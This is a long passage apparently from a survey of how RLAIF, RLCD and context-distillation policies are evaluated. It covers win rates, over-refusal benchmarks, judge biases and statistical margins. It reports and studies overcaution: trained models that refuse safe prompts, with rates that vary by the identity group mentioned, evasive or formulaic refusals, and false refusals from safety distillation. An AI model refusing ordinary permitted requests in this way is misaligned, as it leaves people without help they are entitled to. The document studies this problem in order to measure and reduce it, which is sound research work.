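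In their harmlessness-only test, Yang and colleagues cut the labeling principles to four short instructions, such as choosing the less toxic response, and gave RLCD four matching pairs of phrases. RLCD beat the untrained LLaMA-7B in 80.8% of GPT-4's comparisons, even though its answers were often irrelevant. A meaningless reply to a toxic conversation can easily avoid adding more harm. They report no helpfulness scores for this test, so readers learn about the irrelevant answers only from the paper's comment on them.

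Polite openings are a milder case. Yang and colleagues reworded RLCD's phrases to discourage them, but concede that starting with "Thank you" or "Sorry" does make an answer more harmless in a trivial sense. The preference model was therefore correct to reward these openings by its own standard, but that standard was too narrow.

Counting distinct words can give a rough warning of such formulas. Yang and colleagues took 10,000 words of each policy's answers, with at most 20 words from any one answer, and measured how many of the words and three-word sequences were different. These are the results on the harmlessness prompts with LLaMA-7B data:

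| Policy | Distinct words | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 22.9% | 94.7% |
| RLAIF | 25.9% | 96.7% |
| Context distillation | 20.0% | 91.7% |
| RLCD | 11.0% | 66.4% |

Yang and colleagues attribute RLCD's low percentages of distinct words to repetitive refusals, which were often correct. With LLaMA-30B data, the difference almost disappeared (21.3% for RLCD and 22.1% for RLAIF). Repetitive refusals are a fault only if the model also gives them to ordinary questions. The test can't show whether it does, because most of the prompts come from conversations meant to provoke harm. The helpfulness results can't show this either, because Yang and colleagues trained a separate policy for that task. They never report how the harmlessness policy handles the ordinary requests in the helpfulness set.

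Formulaic responses also appeared in *Constitutional AI* when Bai and colleagues trained assistants for too long. Some assistants became overly harsh, or told most users who sent provocative messages that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Principles that discouraged overreaction seemed to help, though Bai and colleagues judged this only by reading samples.

### What raters are told to prefer

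For *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness often evaded sensitive topics, and the researchers think the new instruction lowered its harmlessness scores and raised those of the assistant trained only to be helpful. The gap between the two assistants' scores was much smaller than in Anthropic's earlier work.

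The instruction can change whether training appears to help. Late in training, the harmlessness Elo score of the assistant trained on both kinds of human label fell, probably because the assistant was becoming more evasive. On an absolute scale, the same assistant became less harmful as training went on. For that measure, crowdworkers rated from 0 to 4 how far they succeeded in getting a model to say something harmful. A language model fine-tuned to predict these ratings then scored 256 answers to each of 64 prompts. Evasive answers do well on this scale, but under the new instruction they lose to equally harmless explanations.

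The instruction may not account for all of the change in the gap, because Anthropic had also switched from Upwork and MTurk workers to workers from Surge AI. Even so, harmlessness scores in *Constitutional AI* partly measure whether a model explains its refusals. That is arguably a better definition of harmlessness for an assistant people will use, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those of Yang and colleagues, whose annotators were encouraged to follow their first reaction.

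### Comparing answers or rating them one at a time

The harmless rate that Lee and colleagues used requires no tie-breaking, but their rates of 88% for RLAIF and 76% for RLHF show how much a pairwise test can depend on it. If the two policies' failures were unrelated, both answers would be harmless for 67% of prompts and both harmful for 3%, so 70% of pairs would tie on harmlessness. Only RLAIF's answer would be harmless in 21% of pairs, and only RLHF's in 9%. RLAIF would win 56% of comparisons if raters broke ties at random, but only 21% if they broke ties by choosing the more helpful answer and that was always RLHF's.

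A harmless rate counts a slightly rude answer the same as bomb-making instructions, and a harmless answer scores no higher for including a good explanation. The rate is therefore useful for counting failures but is a poor measure of how good the harmless answers are.

Preferences and absolute ratings of helpfulness can move in opposite directions. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained a Chinese and English model based on Llama 2 13B, with ChatGPT as the labeler. Annotators compared answers to 240 prompts in 12 categories without knowing which model had written which answer. They also rated each answer individually, marking it as satisfying only if it was honest, harmless and helpful.

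| Policy | Preferred to the starting model | Satisfying answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (by definition) | 62.92% |
| Ordinary RLAIF, early in training | 51.45% | 62.50% |
| Ordinary RLAIF, middle | 58.13% | 58.33% |
| Ordinary RLAIF, late | 54.37% | 54.58% |
| HRLAIF | 56.87% | 65.00% |

In the middle of training, people preferred the RLAIF policy to the other model even though 11 fewer of its 240 answers were satisfactory. It won mostly because of style. When asked what a $25 haircut costs with a 15% tip, both models gave the right total, but the RLAIF policy also showed the calculation and won. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the RLAIF policy answered correctly but added a long, partly inaccurate commentary, which made the answer unsatisfactory.

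A drop of 11 answers could be chance, but other results also suggest a decline. Satisfaction fell again later in training, and the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding fell from 47.26 to 39.42 after 360 steps. The likely cause is the labeler, whose choices matched human checks on 78% of open questions but only 48% of multiple-choice questions and 56% of mathematics problems. HRLAIF, the method Li and colleagues propose, has the labeler check final answers against known solutions before it ranks the reasoning. HRLAIF raised satisfaction above the starting level, but its preference gain was slightly smaller than ordinary RLAIF's, so a helpfulness win rate alone would have ranked HRLAIF lower.

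### What the test sets contain

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the answers in the HH dataset that crowdworkers had preferred as more harmless and sorted them into three groups:

| Preferred "harmless" answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
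| Harmful: does what the user asked, or expresses harmful views | 43.7% |

The labels can still be correct, because the workers only had to choose the less harmful of two answers, and both could be harmful. But a model trained to imitate or prefer such answers will mostly learn from failures. The audit is also limited because the researchers did the sorting themselves and only one person read each conversation.

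Most of the prompts are about topics such as racism, theft or violence, but some workers who were supposed to provoke harmful answers asked what the model would write with alphabet soup, or whether time flows only forward. Refusing to answer these questions is a mistake, but a harmlessness comparison would not penalize it. The dataset also gives these questions the same weight as questions about violent crime.

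These findings affect the accuracy figures in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because both the held-out reward model and the 2,000 test pairs rely on HH labels. If the preferred answer is so often useless or harmful, low agreement with those labels is a weaker sign of bad judgment. But flawed labels don't account for the result from LLaMA-7B, whose preference model did much worse than chance.

PKU-SafeRLHF, the other safety dataset in Liu and colleagues' experiment, has separate labels for the safer answer and the more helpful one. This is a better design, but the experiment made little use of it at test time because GPT-4 gave a single overall score.

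### Testing for over-refusal

A policy can refuse harmful requests because it recognizes harm or because it reacts to alarming words. Over-refusal tests distinguish these causes with harmless questions that look dangerous. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game. Established sets of these questions include XSTest, OR-Bench and OKTest. XSTest also has unsafe prompts, so it can measure both how often a policy refuses safe prompts and how often it answers unsafe ones.

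Chehbouni and colleagues used XSTest to see what models learn from HH. They trained three older models that had no previous safety training, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. They trained one version on only the helpfulness data, another on the full dataset, and a third on the full dataset minus every prompt that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
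|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

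Training on the harmlessness data made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but they also refused between 16% and 34% of safe ones. The rate of wrongful refusals depended on which group a prompt mentioned. When Chehbouni and colleagues put different groups into otherwise identical safe questions, GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. A model like this would do well in a harmlessness comparison even though it refuses some users' ordinary questions.

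Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but some of the models' apologies were for not understanding the question. Safety classifiers can't replace this search because they don't detect over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal of a harmless question is itself safe text, so a classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 correctly marks it as safe. The cost model that Liu and colleagues used has the same limitation. Its scores show that context distillation and RLCD made answers less harmful, but not whether either method caused models to start refusing safe requests.

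Refusals also differ in severity. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades responses from 1 to 5. A full answer gets 1, and a response that declines the exact request but offers a useful, safe alternative gets 2. At 5, the model refuses even safe requests on related subjects, lectures the user or ends the conversation. A yes-or-no test for refusal would not distinguish between most of these grades.

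Newer tests try to make a request's wording less of a clue to whether it is harmful. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a harmless request for a factual explanation with a harmful request to advocate or persuade, both about the same event or institution, so a model can't pass by reacting to the topic. When *Safety for Whom?* added such pairs to a model's self-distillation data, wrongful refusals fell sharply, while refusals of the targeted harmful requests stayed high. At least some over-refusal therefore comes from the choice of training examples and is not an unavoidable result of making a model safe.

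Over-refusal is still a problem in current models. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found it in every audio model it covers, with an average rate of 66.20% for Gemini-2.5. Anthropic now tests harmful and benign requests separately and has harder versions of both tests. A model can improve on one test and get worse on the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

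### When safety context distillation makes answers worse

Meta used context distillation to make Llama 2 safer and reported problems with the method. The developers added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. Instructions with an answer template for a specific type of risk, such as misinformation, raised safety scores more than generic instructions did.

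On ordinary helpful prompts, the same procedure made answers worse and led to more false refusals, so the developers used it only on the provocative prompts. Even there, it could make a good answer vague, because the model gave the instruction too much weight and fell back on general concerns. *Llama 2* reports that they solved this by scoring the answers generated with and without the instruction, and keeping the one generated with it only if their safety reward model rated it higher.

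Yang and colleagues' context distillation baseline had no such filter, so it imitated every answer to the positive prompts, including answers to harmless remarks in the HH data. A filter might have improved the baseline, but Meta's filter relied on a reward model trained on human labels, which none of the three methods is supposed to need. That filter also checked only safety, so a vague answer could still pass if it scored as safer.

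An average helpfulness score can miss an increase in false refusals. Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 with increasing amounts of safety data, up to about 100,000 examples, alongside about 900,000 helpfulness examples. The average helpfulness score hardly changed. False refusals increased, but they were too rare on ordinary requests (about 0.05% even with all the safety data) to affect the average much. They were much more common on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a candy. A test set of only ordinary requests would have shown almost no harm from the extra safety data.

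### Scores that measure general ability

Some tests mainly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of a few dozen models, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

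| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Preference for a model's answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' choices between two models | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another model writes | −42.8% |

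Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting general capability gains as progress on safety. By their measure, a conversation test that ranks models by preference is closer to a capability test than to a safety test, while resistance to jailbreaks is separate from capability. The ETHICS result also suggests that larger models make better labelers because recognizing harm is largely an ability, though a model that has this ability may still cause harm.

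The correlations come from comparing different models, so they apply less directly when every policy starts from LLaMA-7B. They matter more when the training data come from a stronger model such as LLaMA-30B, because part of a helpfulness gain may then come from that model's knowledge. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. For example, an assistant that refuses everything would pass every jailbreak test.

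### Reporting harmlessness and helpfulness together

Researchers should report both kinds of error for the same policy. Here are three invented policies, with two ways of combining their scores:

| Policy | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests answered well | Equal weights | 80% weight on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% | 84.0 | 92.4 |
| B | 90% | 92% | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| C | 88% | 85% | 86.5 | 87.4 |

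C is worse than B on both measures, so no weighting could put it first. A and B are on the frontier, meaning that no other policy matches or beats them on both measures. If w is the weight on refusing harmful requests, A scores 70 + 28w and B scores 92 − 2w, so A scores higher only if w is above about 0.73.

How heavily to weigh harmful answers against failed safe requests depends on who will use the model. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful. Compared with B, A prevents 8 harmful answers but fails an extra 2,178 people with safe requests. A is therefore the better choice only if a harmful answer is at least 272 times as bad as a failed safe request. If 10% of requests are harmful, that figure drops to about 25. The developers of a children's tutor and of a tool for security researchers could reasonably choose different policies from the same table.

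The HH results on XSTest follow the same pattern. If refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones are weighted equally, the full dataset is slightly better than the filtered one for GPT-2 and slightly worse for OPT. For Pythia, the full dataset is better on both measures, so the weights don't affect which dataset comes out ahead.

Researchers can compare training methods by training several policies with each method and plotting each policy's harmlessness against its helpfulness. Bai and colleagues plotted Elo scores this way for saved versions of their assistants. Yang and colleagues could have done the same with the RLCD and RLAIF policies they trained while searching for good settings. The plot would show whether RLCD offers a better trade-off or whether the chosen policies are just at different points on a similar curve.

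Both scores in a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness must come from the same saved version of the model. When Li and colleagues compared variants of their method, they reported the best helpfulness score and the lowest toxicity from each training run, even if these came from different versions, so possibly no single version had both. The helpfulness measure also has to cover more than refusals. A search for phrases like "I can't" would count many irrelevant answers as helpful, along with the reply that deep-dish pizza takes a lot of time, because none of them contain a refusal phrase.

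## How the judge, answer length and sample size affect the ranking

Different judges can rank the same policies differently, even on the same prompts. Yang and colleagues used three kinds of judge: people, GPT-4 and the held-out reward model trained on human labels. They averaged the reward model's scores over each policy's answers. The table lists the methods from best to worst, with these averages in parentheses. People and GPT-4 compared each baseline only with RLCD, so their columns order RLAIF and context distillation by how well each did against RLCD.

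| Task and data | People | GPT-4 | Held-out reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | RLCD, context distillation, RLAIF | RLCD, context distillation, RLAIF | RLCD (1.43), RLAIF (1.11), context distillation (0.80) |
| Harmlessness, 30B | RLCD, RLAIF, context distillation | RLCD, RLAIF, context distillation | RLCD (1.28), context distillation (1.07), RLAIF (0.98) |
| Helpfulness, 7B | RLCD, context distillation, RLAIF | RLCD, RLAIF, context distillation | RLCD (0.98), RLAIF (0.06), context distillation (−0.19) |
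| Helpfulness, 30B | RLCD, RLAIF, context distillation | RLAIF, RLCD, context distillation | RLAIF (0.91), RLCD (0.80), context distillation (−0.28) |

RLCD ranks first on harmlessness with every judge, but the order of the other two methods depends on the judge and the data. With 7B data, people and GPT-4 rank context distillation above RLAIF, while the reward model ranks them the other way around. With 30B data, people and GPT-4 rank RLAIF higher, and the reward model ranks context distillation higher. On helpfulness with 30B data, first place also depends on the judge.

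Some of these reversals are small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, RLAIF's 0.31-point lead over context distillation with 7B data corresponds to a win rate of about 58%, while context distillation's 0.09-point lead with 30B data corresponds to only 52%. Both win rates are rough because they are calculated from average scores instead of the scores of individual answers.

The reward model's scores also give reason to doubt how much a larger labeler helped RLAIF. On harmlessness, people's average scores for RLCD and RLAIF were 2.24 points apart with 7B data and 0.42 points apart with 30B data. The gap between the reward model's scores hardly changed, from 0.32 to 0.30, and RLAIF's score fell from 1.11 to 0.98. The human ratings are probably more reliable, because the reward model was trained on the HH labelers' preferences. Yang and colleagues warn that those labelers' instructions may not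 match what the methods were asked to do, and many of the answers the labelers preferred were useless or harmful.

### Ranking through a common opponent

Ranking RLAIF and context distillation by their results against RLCD assumes that, for a given judge, each policy has the same strength against any opponent. With 7B data, GPT-4 preferred RLCD to RLAIF on harmlessness by odds of 5.6 to 1, and to context distillation by 2.3 to 1. Under that assumption, dividing the first odds by the second implies that context distillation should beat RLAIF by about 2.4 to 1, a win rate of 71%. With 30B data, the same calculation gives RLAIF a win rate of 54% over context distillation.

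The assumption can fail. A judge might prefer RLCD's answers to RLAIF's because they are less offensive, and to context distillation's because they are more detailed. These preferences would not show which baseline the judge would choose in a direct comparison.

Lee and colleagues' human ratings allow a rough check because they include both direct comparisons and comparisons with a common opponent, the SFT model.

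| Direct comparison | Predicted from results against SFT | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over RLHF, summaries | 48% | 50% |
| RLAIF over RLHF, helpful dialogue | 49% | 52% |
| Direct-RLAIF over ordinary RLAIF, same labeler size | 57% | 60% |
| RLAIF with a detailed labeling prompt over a simple one | 54% | 59% |
| RLHF with added AI labels over RLHF alone | 46% | 48% |

The predictions are off by two to five points. These raters ranked several policies' answers to a prompt together, which encourages consistency, so predictions could be off by more when raters compare pairs separately. An inferred win rate of 71% is therefore fairly safe evidence that context distillation was ahead, but 54% is too close to a tie to show which method was better.

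### Agreement between GPT-4 and people

Yang and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against human ratings of 200 examples per comparison. They reduced each human rating to a choice and left out examples where GPT-4 expressed no clear preference.

| Comparison | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD and RLAIF, 7B data | 76.1% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 77.5% |
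| RLCD and context distillation, 7B data | 70.7% | 64.6% | 79.6% | 72.3% |
| RLCD and RLAIF, 30B data | 75.4% | 64.5% | 62.8% | 59.0% |
| RLCD and context distillation, 30B data | 75.1% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 69.1% |

Agreement between people and GPT-4 is mostly between 60% and 80%. It is lowest, at 59.0%, for story outlines by RLCD and RLAIF with 30B data, where people and GPT-4 preferred different policies. With about 200 examples, the margin of error is nearly 7 points, so the true agreement there could be only a little above chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because both policies' outputs were already good.

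Agreement was also low when the judges rated helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 often abstained on these, and its safety training may have kept it from recognizing a useful answer in an offensive conversation. Each abstention counts as half a win, which pulls the win rate toward 50%. If GPT-4 abstained on 20% of examples and chose RLCD in 75% of the rest, the reported win rate would be 70%. GPT-4 chose one answer in the vast majority of cases, so the overall effect is probably small.

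Raw agreement can mislead when one policy wins most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4 and people agreed most often, 86.5% of the time, when comparing the helpfulness of RLCD and the untrained model with 7B data. GPT-4 chose RLCD in 90.7% of those comparisons. If people chose it equally often, the two would agree 83% of the time by chance, and κ would be about 0.2. When comparing the harmlessness of RLCD and context distillation, they agreed 70.7% of the time, but people were close to evenly split, so chance agreement is about 50% and κ is about 0.4. GPT-4's judgments may therefore have followed people's more closely in the harmlessness comparison, despite the lower percentage.

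Newer judges aren't much better than older ones at matching people's preferences. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences between answers in conversations, agreement (κ) was 0.451 for GPT-4o and 0.457 for GPT-5.4. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, it rose from 0.309 to 0.606. Switching to a newer judge should therefore help more with catching factual errors, such as a wrong theater address, than with deciding which of two polite refusals people would prefer.

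Correction for chance explains only part of the difference between agreement of about 85% and a κ of about 0.48 on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues present it as the explanation. With their stated chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78. Their percentage excludes ties in the human labels, which probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

People also disagree with each other. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers chose between the answers in each of 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. They agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, with a κ of 0.48. Lee and colleagues found agreement of 0.6 to 0.7 among their raters on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Agreement of 60% to 80% between GPT-4 and one person therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was wrong where they disagreed.

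### Answer length as a merit or a bias

The policies that Yang and colleagues trained differ greatly in how much they write. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

| Policy | Harmlessness, 7B / 30B | Helpfulness, 7B / 30B | Story outlines, 7B / 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 68 | 79 | 159 |
| RLAIF | 42 / 78 | 35 / 85 | 55 / 89 |
| Context distillation | 27 / 31 | 34 / 38 | 81 / 59 |
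| RLCD | 67 / 73 | 118 / 108 | 116 / 139 |

Methods that wrote longer answers also did better on helpfulness. With 7B data, RLCD's answers were more than three times as long as either baseline's, and it beat both easily. With 30B data, RLAIF's answers grew from 35 to 85 tokens and it did about as well as RLCD, while context distillation still wrote short answers and trailed. RLAIF's improvement with a larger labeler could come from better labels, longer answers, or better labels that led the policy to write longer answers.

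Answer length doesn't fully explain the ranking. The untrained model wrote longer helpfulness answers than RLAIF or context distillation did with 7B data, yet it lost to RLCD by a wider margin than either of them. Its story outlines were also the longest, mainly because bad formatting made them run on to the length limit. With 30B data, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines to RLCD's, although RLCD's were one and a half times as long.

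The harmlessness comparison with 7B data is the most suspicious case. RLCD's answers were 2.5 times as long as context distillation's, which may be why GPT-4 preferred RLCD while people rated the two equally. GPT-4 could also have noticed qualities that people missed when they went with their first reaction.

Whether a longer answer is better depends on what the extra length adds. A list of Edison's inventions is more useful than "The light bulb", but adding detail to directions that lead to the wrong street doesn't help. Yang and colleagues treat length mostly as a merit and suggest that the model trained with RLCD learned that longer answers are more helpful. But Askell and colleagues' definition of helpfulness includes being as concise as possible, so by that standard a longer answer is better only if the added text is useful.

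### How length correction works

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would win if both answers were equally long. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a + b × length of A / length of B)

They then set the ratio of lengths to 1, so the corrected win rate is sigmoid(a + b). RLAIF's summaries averaged 164 characters and the SFT model's 132, a ratio of about 1.24. The correction lowered RLAIF's win rate from 71% to 59%. These figures would fit a slope b of about 2.2, so making a summary 10% longer would raise its win rate by about 5 percentage points in an otherwise even match.

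| Comparison | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT, summaries | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF over SFT, summaries | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF, summaries | 50% | 47% |
| RLAIF with a small labeler over SFT, summaries | 68% | 59% |
| Direct-RLAIF over SFT, summaries | 74% | 65% |
| RLAIF over SFT, helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT, helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |

Correcting for length removes more than half of RLAIF's lead over SFT on summaries, but RLAIF and RLHF remain close because their answers are about equally long. The larger labeler's small remaining advantage also disappears, with both versions of RLAIF scoring 59%. On harmless dialogue, the correction slightly raises the harmless rate, from 88% to 91% for RLAIF and from 76% to 78% for RLHF, probably because longer replies have more room for something harmful.

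Correcting for length can also remove a result. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement over SFT from either RLAIF or RLHF after this correction.

The method assumes that the regression correctly models how length affects preference, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and it removes the value of useful extra content along with that of padding. The assumption would be less reliable for RLCD, whose helpfulness answers with 7B data averaged 118 tokens, compared with 34 for context distillation. Few pairs would have equal lengths, so the corrected figure would depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. It would be better to train the policies to write answers of similar length, and Lee and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training loss for this purpose.

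Studies conflict on whether current judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any of their 21 judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from doctors. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher.

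The measurements differ in ways that could explain this. Ansari and colleagues compared answers to the same question and adjusted for which model wrote them, whereas a simple correlation can miss a preference for longer answers if those answers are worse in other respects. Their judges also had to score completeness, and a longer medical answer may deserve a higher score for it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports no length bias in a Skywork model but some in three others, and notes that a single accuracy figure can hide this difference. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of length for their own judge and task.

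### Position bias

Many judges tend to choose the answer in a particular position. Yang and colleagues put the answers in random order, so this tendency doesn't systematically help either method. It does make differences look smaller. If a judge follows position in a share q of comparisons and otherwise prefers policy A at a rate p, A's observed win rate is

q / 2 + (1 − q) × p

If q is 20% and p is 80%, the result is 74%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, so it most distorts the comparisons that are already hardest to judge.

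Norman and colleagues showed every pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The bias ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3.8 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. They switched off the models' reasoning, so the figures might differ with it on.

A stable judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of any judge, yet it almost always gave the same verdict when a pair was repeated in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992. Getting the same verdict from such a judge three times therefore doesn't show that the verdict is unbiased.

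Position bias measured on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases, and in 794 of them it chose the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases. The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini mostly favored the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026).

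The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. This removes the advantage of position but discards information. Awuni and colleagues found that four older families of open models reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma 2 on 78.8%. A judge choosing at random would reverse on 50%, so random error alone can't explain these rates. After the correction, more than half of the pairs were ties, including some where the judge may have had a real preference.

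Position bias affects labelers as well as judges. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the summaries, 94% of the largest PaLM 2 labeler's position-driven choices went to the first summary, while 99% of the smallest labeler's went to the second. Yang and colleagues suspect that LLaMA-7B also favored the second answer, which would have added noise to RLAIF's labels but not to RLCD's.

### Self-preference

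A judge may also favor answers that it wrote itself. Winning often in its own rankings doesn't prove this, because its answers may really be better. Ansari and colleagues therefore compare how different judges rank the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 put its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but this overstates its bias because the judges as a group also ranked its answers best. Its self-preference was 0.97 places. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so they were probably responding to style or reasoning habits more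 than to names.

This measure shows that judges disagree systematically, but not which of them is right, and the doctors' review of the answers was still incomplete. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that uses only wrong answers. Under this test, a judge is biased if it favors its own wrong answer more often than a similarly bad answer from another model of comparable ability. Some judges are biased against their own answers. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference on a set of difficult prompts ranged from −38% to +90%, depending on the judge.

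GPT-4 wrote none of the final answers in the experiments by Yang and colleagues or by Liu and colleagues, so a judge's preference for its own answers can't explain their rankings. A judge can also favor answers from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues never let a model judge its own answers, but answers still received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from other judges. Familiar wording may be part of the reason, since each token in an answer was about twice as predictable to judges from the same family. A 6.7-point bias is larger than most of the gaps between RLCD and RLAIF in *Curriculum-RLAIF*.

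### Preference leakage

Preference leakage is a less obvious form of the same problem, in which the judge is related to the model that produced the *training data*. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three relationships. The judge and the data-producing model can be the same model, one can descend from the other through fine-tuning or imitation, or both can belong to one family. The trained policy learns the style and format of its data, and the judge rewards them.

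To measure this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student on each set of answers with SFT, then had the same three models judge the students against each other. They compared students in pairs, with the two students' teachers as judges. Their score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate with both. If two equally good students each win 60% of comparisons when their own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

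For students based on Qwen 2.5 14B, the leakage score averaged 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 21.9% for Llama and Gemini. If two students were equally good, a score of 27.9% would mean that each won 64% of the time with one judge and 36% with the other, which is enough to reverse a ranking. Smaller students showed more leakage, perhaps because they learn surface features more easily than substance. Leakage also increased with the share of a student's data that came from the related model.

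The score for GPT-4o and Llama was only 1.7%. This could mean that neither model favored its student, or that the two judge answers similarly and favored the same student. If they judge similarly, GPT-4o may not be a fully independent judge in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, where Llama 3.3 70B labeled the pairs for RLAIF but had no part in RLCD.

Leakage could affect the three methods differently. Context distillation copies a teacher's wording, so a judge related to the teacher might favor it, while a judge related to the labeler might favor RLAIF. Yang and colleagues' experiments avoid most of this risk because LLaMA models produced the data and GPT-4 judged the outputs. The risk is greater in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4 was the teacher, labeler and judge.

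### What 200 or 1,000 comparisons can show

Yang and colleagues print their win rates without margins of error, but readers can estimate them. For a win rate p from n independent comparisons, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

GPT-4's 69.7% in 1,000 comparisons has a 95% margin of error of 2.8 points, so the interval runs from about 67% to 73%. The interval for 47.8% runs from about 45% to 51%, which includes a tie at 50%.

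The margin of error for an average human score depends on the standard deviation of the individual ratings. If the standard deviation is 2 points on the eight-point scale, the 95% margin for 200 ratings is 1.96 × 2 / √200, or 0.28 points. The margin would be 0.21 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 0.35 with one of 2.5.

| Judge | Comparison | RLCD's result | Margin | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
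| GPT-4 | Context distillation, harmlessness, 7B | 69.7% | 2.8 points | RLCD wins |
| GPT-4 | RLAIF, helpfulness, 30B | 47.8% | 3.1 points | Too close to call |
| People | RLAIF, harmlessness, 7B | 5.62 | 0.28 | RLCD wins |
| People | Context distillation, harmlessness, 30B | 4.80 | 0.28 | RLCD barely ahead |
| People | RLAIF, harmlessness, 30B | 4.71 | 0.28 | Too close to call |
| People | Context distillation, harmlessness, 7B | 4.51 | 0.28 | Tie |

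A score of 4.50 is a tie, so 5.62 is a clear win under any plausible standard deviation. At 4.51, neither policy has a visible lead, though there could still be a small real difference.

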